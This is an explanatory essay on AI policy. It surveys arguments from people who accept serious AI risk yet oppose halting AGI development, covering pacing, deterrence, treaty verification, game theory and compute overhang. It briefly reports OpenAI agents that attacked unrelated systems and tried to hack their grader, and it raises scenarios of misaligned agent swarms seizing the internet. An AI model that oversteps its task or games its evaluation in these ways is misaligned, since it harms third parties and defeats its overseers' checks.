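# Accepting serious AI risk without halting AGI development: the policy positions and their arguments

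## Who accepts serious AI risk but opposes a halt?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders believe it could kill millions of people or permanently leave humans without control of their own affairs. Some people who accept that the danger is serious demand that the work stop, while others think that nobody can stop it or that nobody should. AI executives often take the latter view, as do some philosophers and security scholars.

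Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for this position at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* for the company. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how far it gets ahead of people. The timing was also political, as Democrats take control of both houses of the US Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could revive legislation that stalled while President Trump dismissed calls for regulation.

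### The technology and the feared outcomes

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in almost every field. Amodei prefers his own term, "powerful AI", for something between AGI and superintelligence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes this as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

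A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute matters to policy because it depends on specialised chips, which governments can count, tax or withhold. Lawmakers can also use compute to define roughly which models a rule covers. For example, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for every model above a compute threshold.

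Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model on huge amounts of human writing and then on tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and this process can produce habits that nobody wanted. Amodei likens it more to growing something than to building it. In one example from the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the damage was small, but thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

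Catastrophic risk, in this debate, is the chance of mass death or of lasting human loss of control. There are four main routes to it:

- **Misuse.** A terrorist, for example, gets a model's help in making a pathogen.
- **Misaligned AI.** The system itself acts against people, whatever its makers intended.
- **Seizure of power.** A government, a company or a small group uses AI to escape the checks on it. Amodei's example is an army of autonomous drones that would obey orders human soldiers might refuse.
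- **War.** States fight over who gets the technology first, or AI makes an existing conflict worse.

Amodei's list of five dangers includes the first three of these, along with economic disruption and the side effects of very fast scientific progress. It has no separate entry for war between states, the danger that most concerns the advocates of deterrence discussed below.

### Halt, pause and pacing

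A halt ends the development of more capable AI, either permanently or until someone shows that going further is safe. A pause stops development for a limited time, at one developer or at all of them. Pacing deliberately slows progress without stopping it.

All three concern new and stronger models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do now. Businesses would keep finding uses for existing models, and researchers would keep studying them. A halt would forgo what future models might do, which is a large loss if the optimists are right about medicine.

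Advocates of pacing use the term to distinguish themselves from the other two camps. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this does not mean halting training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one mechanism, a checkpoint: when a model reaches a defined capability threshold, its developer must produce evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

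In practice, pacing AI development can include pausing it. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks earlier in the year. A checkpoint that no developer knew how to pass would also amount to a halt until someone passed it. So people like Amodei oppose a general stop across the industry, above all one with no agreed way of ending, rather than every pause.

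### The calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The companies did not stop. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them in six months. He now thinks that studying current models would be worth the time.

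Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. They believe that neither a six-month delay nor a more conscientious builder would prevent this. They instead urge an international treaty to stop the work in every country, with strict controls on advanced chips.

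The third call, issued in October 2025, was a single sentence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the call was for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

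These demands differ in what they would forbid. The 2023 letter called for a fixed-term pause on training runs above a certain level. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, has no end date, and does not address enforcement, so a signatory could keep building AGI up to some undefined point. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines the two approaches by banning superintelligence permanently and pausing other advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

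### "It cannot be stopped" and "it should not be stopped"

People who reject these demands tend to give two kinds of reason in one breath, and it helps to pull them apart.

The first is a prediction about how companies and states behave. In January 2026 Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. He said that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no enforcement mechanism that could get them to stop. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a milder version, in which a pause might be feasible in principle but would soon collapse because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind.

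The second kind of reason is a judgement about whether a halt would be good. Someone who thinks that AGI will probably cure most diseases, and that this is worth the risk, has grounds to oppose a halt even if every government were ready to sign a perfectly enforceable treaty.

A person can doubt that a halt is achievable without thinking it undesirable, and vice versa. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that it was not, and that he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, an argument that applies even if a halt is possible. Proof that inspectors could verify a chip treaty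 would therefore bear heavily on Karnofsky's position but hardly affect Bostrom's.

Amodei predicts that the rest of the world would not join a halt and also judges that a halt would be undesirable, but the judgement depends partly on the prediction. In November he gave three reasons for it: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. The first reason counts against a halt only if authoritarian states would not join it. If they would, his argument rests on the benefits and his confidence in safety. He adds that if he and his colleagues ever came to think safe AI impossible, "we would stop". That can only be a promise about Anthropic, since he thinks the rest of the world would not follow.

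His view of what is feasible has also changed. In January he called even "substantially slowing" the technology untenable. He thought only a slight moderation was possible, with export controls on chips holding China back and the democracies using some of their lead to be more careful. By September he was writing that companies must slow down, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The obstacles he had described in January, commercial rivalry and China's distrust, were still there. His sense of the danger had changed, he writes, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because the OpenAI agents had run amok. He does not flatly contradict himself, since slowing down is less than stopping, but it looks as if some of what he had presented as impossible had only seemed to require too great a sacrifice.

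### Five positions

People who believe AI poses serious risks but oppose a halt disagree about what to do instead. Their proposals fall into roughly five groups.

Amodei argues that careful developers should be at the front, within a coalition of democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more openly military case for American leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The case for deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that nears dominance through AI, and want to use that threat to maintain a stable standoff.

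Bostrom is the main source for the argument that waiting does harm. He reasons largely from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, not those of people who might exist. Karnofsky has done much to develop the if-then commitment, which is a promise to apply stated safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability.

The last group bases its argument on the spread of technology. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling developers gets harder as their number grows, so society has to become better at adapting to what they release. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

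| Position | Holders | Main argument | Preferred alternative to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers or democracies should lead | Amodei; Aschenbrenner | Somebody will build AGI, and the outcome depends on who does it and how | Export controls on chips, a coalition of democracies, competition between companies on safety |
| Rivals should deter one another | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No great power will sit still while another gains control of superintelligence | A mutual threat of sabotage, and efforts to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists |
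| Waiting costs too many lives | Bostrom; Amodei in part | People are dying now of conditions that advanced AI might cure | Fast progress to AGI, then a short pause before full deployment |
| Developers should go on but brake at danger points | Karnofsky; Altman and Brockman; Amodei | Danger arrives with particular capabilities, and developers can test for those | If-then commitments, checkpoints, outside evaluators inside companies |
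| Society should be made resilient | Bernardi and colleagues; Toner | Capabilities spread to many hands whatever the leading companies do | Stronger defences against cyberattack and disease, built during the adaptation buffer |

Amodei appears three times and could also be placed in the last row, since he expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against badly made AI. His belief in the benefits is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also combine positions. They value competition because it spreads power and accept that countries have a stake in having the best systems, but they still want limits. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had announced in September that the company was building an automated AI researcher, while calling for shared international standards.

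Some of these positions are hard to combine. Amodei admits that a leading company can move its competitors towards better practice but also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because competitors also copy the race to superintelligence, and the better practices are not nearly good enough. Deterrence is also hard to combine with democratic leadership, because a credible threat of sabotage applies to an American project that pulls ahead as much as to a Chinese one. And anyone who counts the deaths caused by each month of delay has to include the months that pacing would add.

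The resilience group is the least committed to opposing a halt. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, and a government could stockpile vaccines while negotiating a treaty.

### How likely do they think catastrophe is?

Few of these people give numerical estimates, and the estimates cover different outcomes. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Hendrycks gave a figure above 80 per cent in 2023, two years before the paper on deterrence. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and in March 2024 estimated the chance that AI ends humanity at "10% or 20%". Altman has preferred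 to describe the risk in words, saying in January 2023 that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

In his 2026 essays, Amodei describes the risks in words rather than percentages. He wrote in January that misalignment has "a measurable probability" and that if people act decisively "our odds are good". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his warning of a serious risk, over a few years, of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". In September he worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. By November he was saying that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small".

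Amodei's 25 per cent was a forecast that allowed for bad choices, while "very small" describes the risk if people choose well, so the later phrase doesn't have to mean that he has become more optimistic. He objects to treating AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds. His case for continuing development depends on the conditional claim, which thezvi complains he asserts more than he argues for. He also gives no estimate of how likely people are to make the right choices, which a reader would need to know.

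Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, did not doubt Amodei's sincerity, but observed that the January essay also worked as marketing, since Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful company. Suspicion of a commercial motive applies most directly to the claim that careful builders can make the risk small. A company has a less obvious reason to tell customers that there is a one in four chance of disaster, though a reputation for candour also has some value.

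### Where the group ends

People who think the danger is negligible also oppose a halt, but they don't belong to the group described here. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has rated extinction by AI as less likely than extinction by asteroid. Neither thinks there is a serious risk, so neither has to explain why one is worth running. Amodei says many US policymakers share this view and has criticised them for it.

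The line between this group and those who want a halt is less clear than the rhetoric suggests. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The 2025 statement would forbid superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. A strict enough limit could have much the same effect as a ban with conditions for lifting it, and the difference would then be who decides when the conditions are met.

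Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are a borderline case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did and to spread over decades because institutions change slowly. They are close to the sceptics in regarding catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence as too speculative to justify drastic policy. Yet they take misuse, accidents and concentrated power seriously, and they recommend resilience, partly because it would help even if they are wrong about superintelligence. Their remedy fits the last row of the table, but they accept only part of the premise that the others in that row share.

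## Can AGI development be stopped?

People who say that nobody can stop AGI rely on four claims about the world:

1. Many companies and states are able to build it.
2. Each of them gains by continuing when the others stop.
3. The method is known, and it gets cheaper every year.
4. Nobody can check whether the others have really stopped.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the formula for powerful AI can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from data and raw computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He also argues that others would continue if some stopped, but only his claim that authoritarian states would continue rules out a halt. If a single company is easy to replace, that is an argument for a law that covers all companies. The limits of national law are in turn an argument for a treaty, which he dismisses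 in a single sentence as unenforceable because the technology is so valuable.

Yet in the same essay Amodei recommends export controls on chips, which he says in a footnote "appear to mostly just work". They work because very few factories can make advanced chips, and a treaty would rely on the same bottleneck. Withholding chips from a country is simpler than checking what it does with the chips it has, so his position is consistent. But he doesn't explain why the bottleneck would be useless for that checking.

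Two groups have worked out in detail how a stop might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this strategy Plan A. They accept part of the inevitability argument. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it.

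### Why each side keeps going

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop or continue developing AGI. A country scores 4 if it continues alone and wins the race, 3 if both stop, 2 if both continue, and 1 if it stops while the other continues and wins. If the technology kills everyone, both score 0.

| A's choice | B's choice | Scores if winning is safe (A, B) | Scores if any winner has an even chance of killing everyone (A, B) |
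|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Continue | Stop | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 |
| Stop | Continue | 1, 4 | 0.5, 2 |
| Continue | Continue | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If winning is safe, A does better by continuing, whether or not B stops. A scores 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. The same reasoning applies to B, so both continue and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop does not solve it alone, because each side does better by breaking it.

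A 50% chance of death halves every score except the one for stopping together. A should then stop if B stops (3 against 2) and continue if B continues (1 against 0.5). This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

One game becomes the other at a specific level of risk. If *p* is the chance that winning is fatal, continuing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*), which falls below the 3 for stopping together once *p* exceeds one quarter. Scoring death at −6 instead of 0 lowers the threshold to one tenth. The scores are invented, so these thresholds aren't comparable with published estimates of the risk, but they show that stopping together can be a government's best outcome even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares believe *p* is nearly 1. If it is 1, a country gains nothing by continuing, even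 when its rival continues.

This depends on both sides seeing the danger. If B thinks winning is safe, B will continue, and then A does best to continue too, however frightened A is. Scher and colleagues describe the AI companies as stuck in this kind of collective action problem, and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

Many AI executives believe the danger is real but smaller if they win. Suppose each side puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent for its own system and 50 per cent for its rival's. Continuing alone is then worth 3.6, more than the 3 from both stopping, so the prisoner's dilemma returns even though both sides fear a catastrophe. Persuading leaders that AI is dangerous will therefore not be enough to stop development if each believes their own engineers are more careful than their rival's.

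The table also assumes that neither side can watch the other. If B can see A restart and follow quickly, A gains only a short head start by cheating, and the prize of 4 shrinks. How much it shrinks depends on how soon B would notice and how fast A could get ahead in the meantime.

### The falling cost of a forbidden capability

A limit on compute becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. If the yearly factor is 6, it will need about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

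The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. If the compute needed to train a given capability keeps falling, one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years at the slower rate of decline, or about two and a half years at the faster rate.

The treaty would also let people keep small clusters outside inspected buildings, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, such a cluster needs about two years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to be a good way to cheat. After five years, the cluster could reach the same capability in three days if efficiency tripled each year, or in a little over two hours if it rose sixfold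 each year. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong anyway.

This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Efficiency improves because researchers devise new methods, test them and share the results. The cap on training would already prevent many of those tests, since some improvements only become apparent at large scale; one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A ban on the research itself would remove many of the people and most of the open exchange. If the two together cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the capability in the example would still need about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, and would take more than eleven years to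 fall below the monitored range. The 1.5 is only an illustration, since no government has tried such a ban.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That is few enough for governments to interview them and protect any who become whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

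Sudden jumps worry them more than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that might come without warning, and so might a method that needs hardly any specialised hardware. A participant in the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that there have been few radical new designs that work on far less compute than the frontier uses. Their rarity is somewhat reassuring over five years, but much less so over thirty.

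Plan A also aims to slow algorithmic progress, but it would have AI companies publish how they train their models. Critics in the same debate find this perverse. One of them points out that the transformer spread because Google researchers published it, and would rather restrict advanced knowledge to people with a security clearance. One of the scenario's authors answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant warned that if only Washington and Beijing knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

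### Checking on a rival

Many organisations can train some sort of AI, but few can train a frontier model, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Few firms supply those chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, contributed some of the text of Plan A, so his account is sympathetic to it.

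Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A halt must therefore eventually be worldwide, but only these two governments need to agree at the start. Scher and colleagues expect them to bring in most other countries with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

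The two plans build on this bottleneck in different ways.

| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A halt, for decades if need be, until superintelligence can be built safely | Slower progress, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| Limit on models | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, with a long pause at the level of top human experts |
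| Chips | All but small clusters in monitored buildings | Nearly all in licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors |
| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence | Methods made public, and no runaway automation of AI research |
| Answer to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions first, then other means of disrupting the work | Destruction of the data centres built since the deal |

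Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption data, satellite imagery and other open sources, and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because monitoring can start at the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the machines, because remote methods of checking what a chip is doing are still immature. The proposal rejects voluntary declarations because each side would assume the other was hiding something.

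According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent that a cheat could hide. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the figure is about 99 per cent of the compute that matters. The first monitoring equipment would cost billions of dollars, and after that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The project expects the equipment to be ready in another year or two.

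Plan A calculates that a country which hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress driven by AI itself. But if research were unrestricted and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the hidden chips could do what the country's whole stock can do now in less than four years. The estimate therefore seems to depend on slower algorithmic progress, and inspectors would find algorithmic research much harder to detect than a data centre. The claim that nobody can verify compliance is wrong about chips, at least for some years, but it is much stronger for algorithmic research.

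Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. Under Plan A, each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would build them abroad, with the Americans building in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese in Canada. A rival could then destroy the machines without attacking the owner's home soil. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Mongolia and Canada merely as convenient locations. He also doubts that it would keep the peace, because a nuclear submarine deters by surviving a first strike, whereas a data centre that anyone can destroy tempts its owner to use it, and its enemy to attack it, at the first alarm. He doesn't reject cooperation with China, and he grants that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software work.

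*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal explains in detail how the two governments would see each other's computers but gives no procedure for making decisions together. Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough for the ceiling to rise, and a disagreement over that could end the deal even if neither side cheated. The draft treaty provides for an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The treaty is also less exposed to this problem in its early years, because a fixed limit requires fewer joint decisions than a moving one.

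Neither group claims that its arrangement would last forever. Scher and colleagues think theirs would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could undermine it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons why the scenario doesn't recommend a complete and permanent pause (Plan S): the agreement would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have. The consequences of a collapse are among the possible harms of a pause, which Joe Carlsmith and others have examined. Even so, one of Plan A's authors told a critic that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better".

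### What earlier restraints show

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, although no law required it. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules graded by risk. The moratorium shows that a research community can stop voluntarily. But it was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the people who agreed to it had little money at stake.

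Human cloning is a better case for those who think a halt can last. After the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce children. The United Nations' 2005 declaration on cloning was non-binding, and the technique has been public for decades, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human birth. Most people find the idea repellent, and the procedure is dangerous for mother and child. It also wouldn't make a country rich or help it win a war, so in terms of the game above, a country had little to gain by continuing alone.

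The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons for about two decades. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and ran partly behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

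A state might value AGI as much as biological weapons, and AGI is worth far more commercially. But AGI development is easier to monitor. A frontier data centre can use as much power as a city, while a laboratory that breeds anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union's violation of the convention is therefore good evidence that states will break an agreement that nobody checks. It is weaker evidence that they would break one with on-site auditors, unless the banned activity is research that needs only a few machines.

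Astral Codex Ten draws its warning from nuclear arms control, which had inspectors. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme lasted less than three years before the United States withdrew in 2018. Governments left both arrangements for political reasons, which better sensors would not have changed, and not because one side had secretly built an arsenal. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suspects that an agreed slowdown in AI might be harder to reach than the superpowers' arms treaties were.

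### Whether anyone wants to

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64 per cent wanted superintelligence held back until it was proven safe, or never built. Both polls are more than a year old, and neither measured how much income, medical progress or safety from China people would give up for slower development. In January Amodei acknowledged that the public was very worried about AI, but noted that this had not yet changed policy.

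Governments are further from agreeing to a halt. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept one, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Plan A puts the chance of anything like its scenario happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent, 80,000 Hours reports. Semafor's commentator compared the scenario to a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to set aside politics and greed.

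Scher and colleagues argue that China might sign because it is behind, so a treaty that held both countries level would improve its position, and because its leaders have their own reasons to fear social disruption and loss of control. By the same logic, the United States has the most to give up, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their treaty's downsides. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. This seems to conflict with the estimate that China would catch up in six months, but both could be true, since China might close the gap quickly and then slow down once it had no American lead to follow.

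Alexandr Wang is an unlikely critic of the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, since he co-wrote the deterrence paper in 2025 and now runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that superintelligence was "arriving", but he also attacked as "lazy" the habit of treating it as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe, as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), and pointed to a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, that all laboratories devote the vast majority of their compute to customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

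Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, called for an immediate stop to training new frontier models and for negotiations with China. He also pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Wang's remarks are therefore weak evidence that the industry would accept a halt. The compute proposal is more interesting, because Kokotajlo suggests writing a version of it into law, with perhaps 80 per cent of a company's compute reserved for customers and 20 per cent for research. This rule would slow development without stopping it, and auditors could check it using much the same tools that a stricter agreement would need.

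Those tools take time to build, and in *On The Adolescence of Technology* the blogger Zvi faults Amodei for not discussing even the capacity to slow down later if necessary. He quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who thinks the burden of proof has shifted. In 2023 Anthropic said it should assume that alignment might be very hard until it had evidence to the contrary. By January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments did anything much more drastic. If a government waits for such evidence before it starts counting chips, a halt may become impossible in the meantime.

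Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that AGI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. In the coordination game, each side continues because it expects the other to continue, and company leaders who tell governments that nobody will ever stop strengthen that expectation. Those leaders may still be right about how governments will behave.

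## Could a pause increase the danger?

Even if governments managed to pause AI development, people might end up in more danger than if it had continued. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), six months after the open letter that asked for a pause. She puts the burden of proof on advocates of a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum, replied that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. Katja Grace had taken a similar position in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had no firm view on any particular measure, but thought that the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be "probably".

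Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues for restraint and also sets out how it could do net harm. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes a halt, but he writes only for himself. His case for restraint is that safety work takes time. If making the next generation of AI safe takes two years and developers build it in one, they fail, however good their researchers are. He argues that anyone who thinks this could happen and still rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die if it does. He therefore wants governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they have the option of using them. He would expect a perfectly coordinated world to delay superintelligence by several years. His doubts are about what real governments would do, and many overlap with Belrose's.

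### Overhang

An overhang is unused capacity, such as chips, that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose the compute a leading developer can use for one training run grows fivefold a year. A law then bans training more capable models for two years, while factories keep making chips and companies keep buying them. When the law expires, the developer can use 5 × 5 = 25 times as much compute as it used for its last model. If that model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the next could take 2.5 × 10²⁷.

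The developer would have reached the same figure on the same date without a pause. The pause removes the models in between, which Belrose thinks keep people safe. Engineers rarely get anything complicated right the first time, so they need to see a system misbehave, correct it and try again. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, they can also use the well-tested old one to help check the new one. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in capability.

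The size of the jump depends on what companies do during the pause. Belrose's own figures cover only improvements in chips. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, a trend that would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Over two years, the same trend would make them only 1.7 times faster. Most of the 25-fold jump must therefore come from companies buying more chips, and they have less reason to do that if they can't train anything bigger.

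| During a two-year pause | Jump in compute at the end | Jump if algorithms also improve at their past rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable compute keeps growing fivefold a year | 25 | 200 |
| Growth falls to twofold a year | 4 | 32 |
| Companies replace old chips with better ones but spend no more in total | up to 1.7 | up to 14 |
| Companies buy no chips | 1 | 8 |

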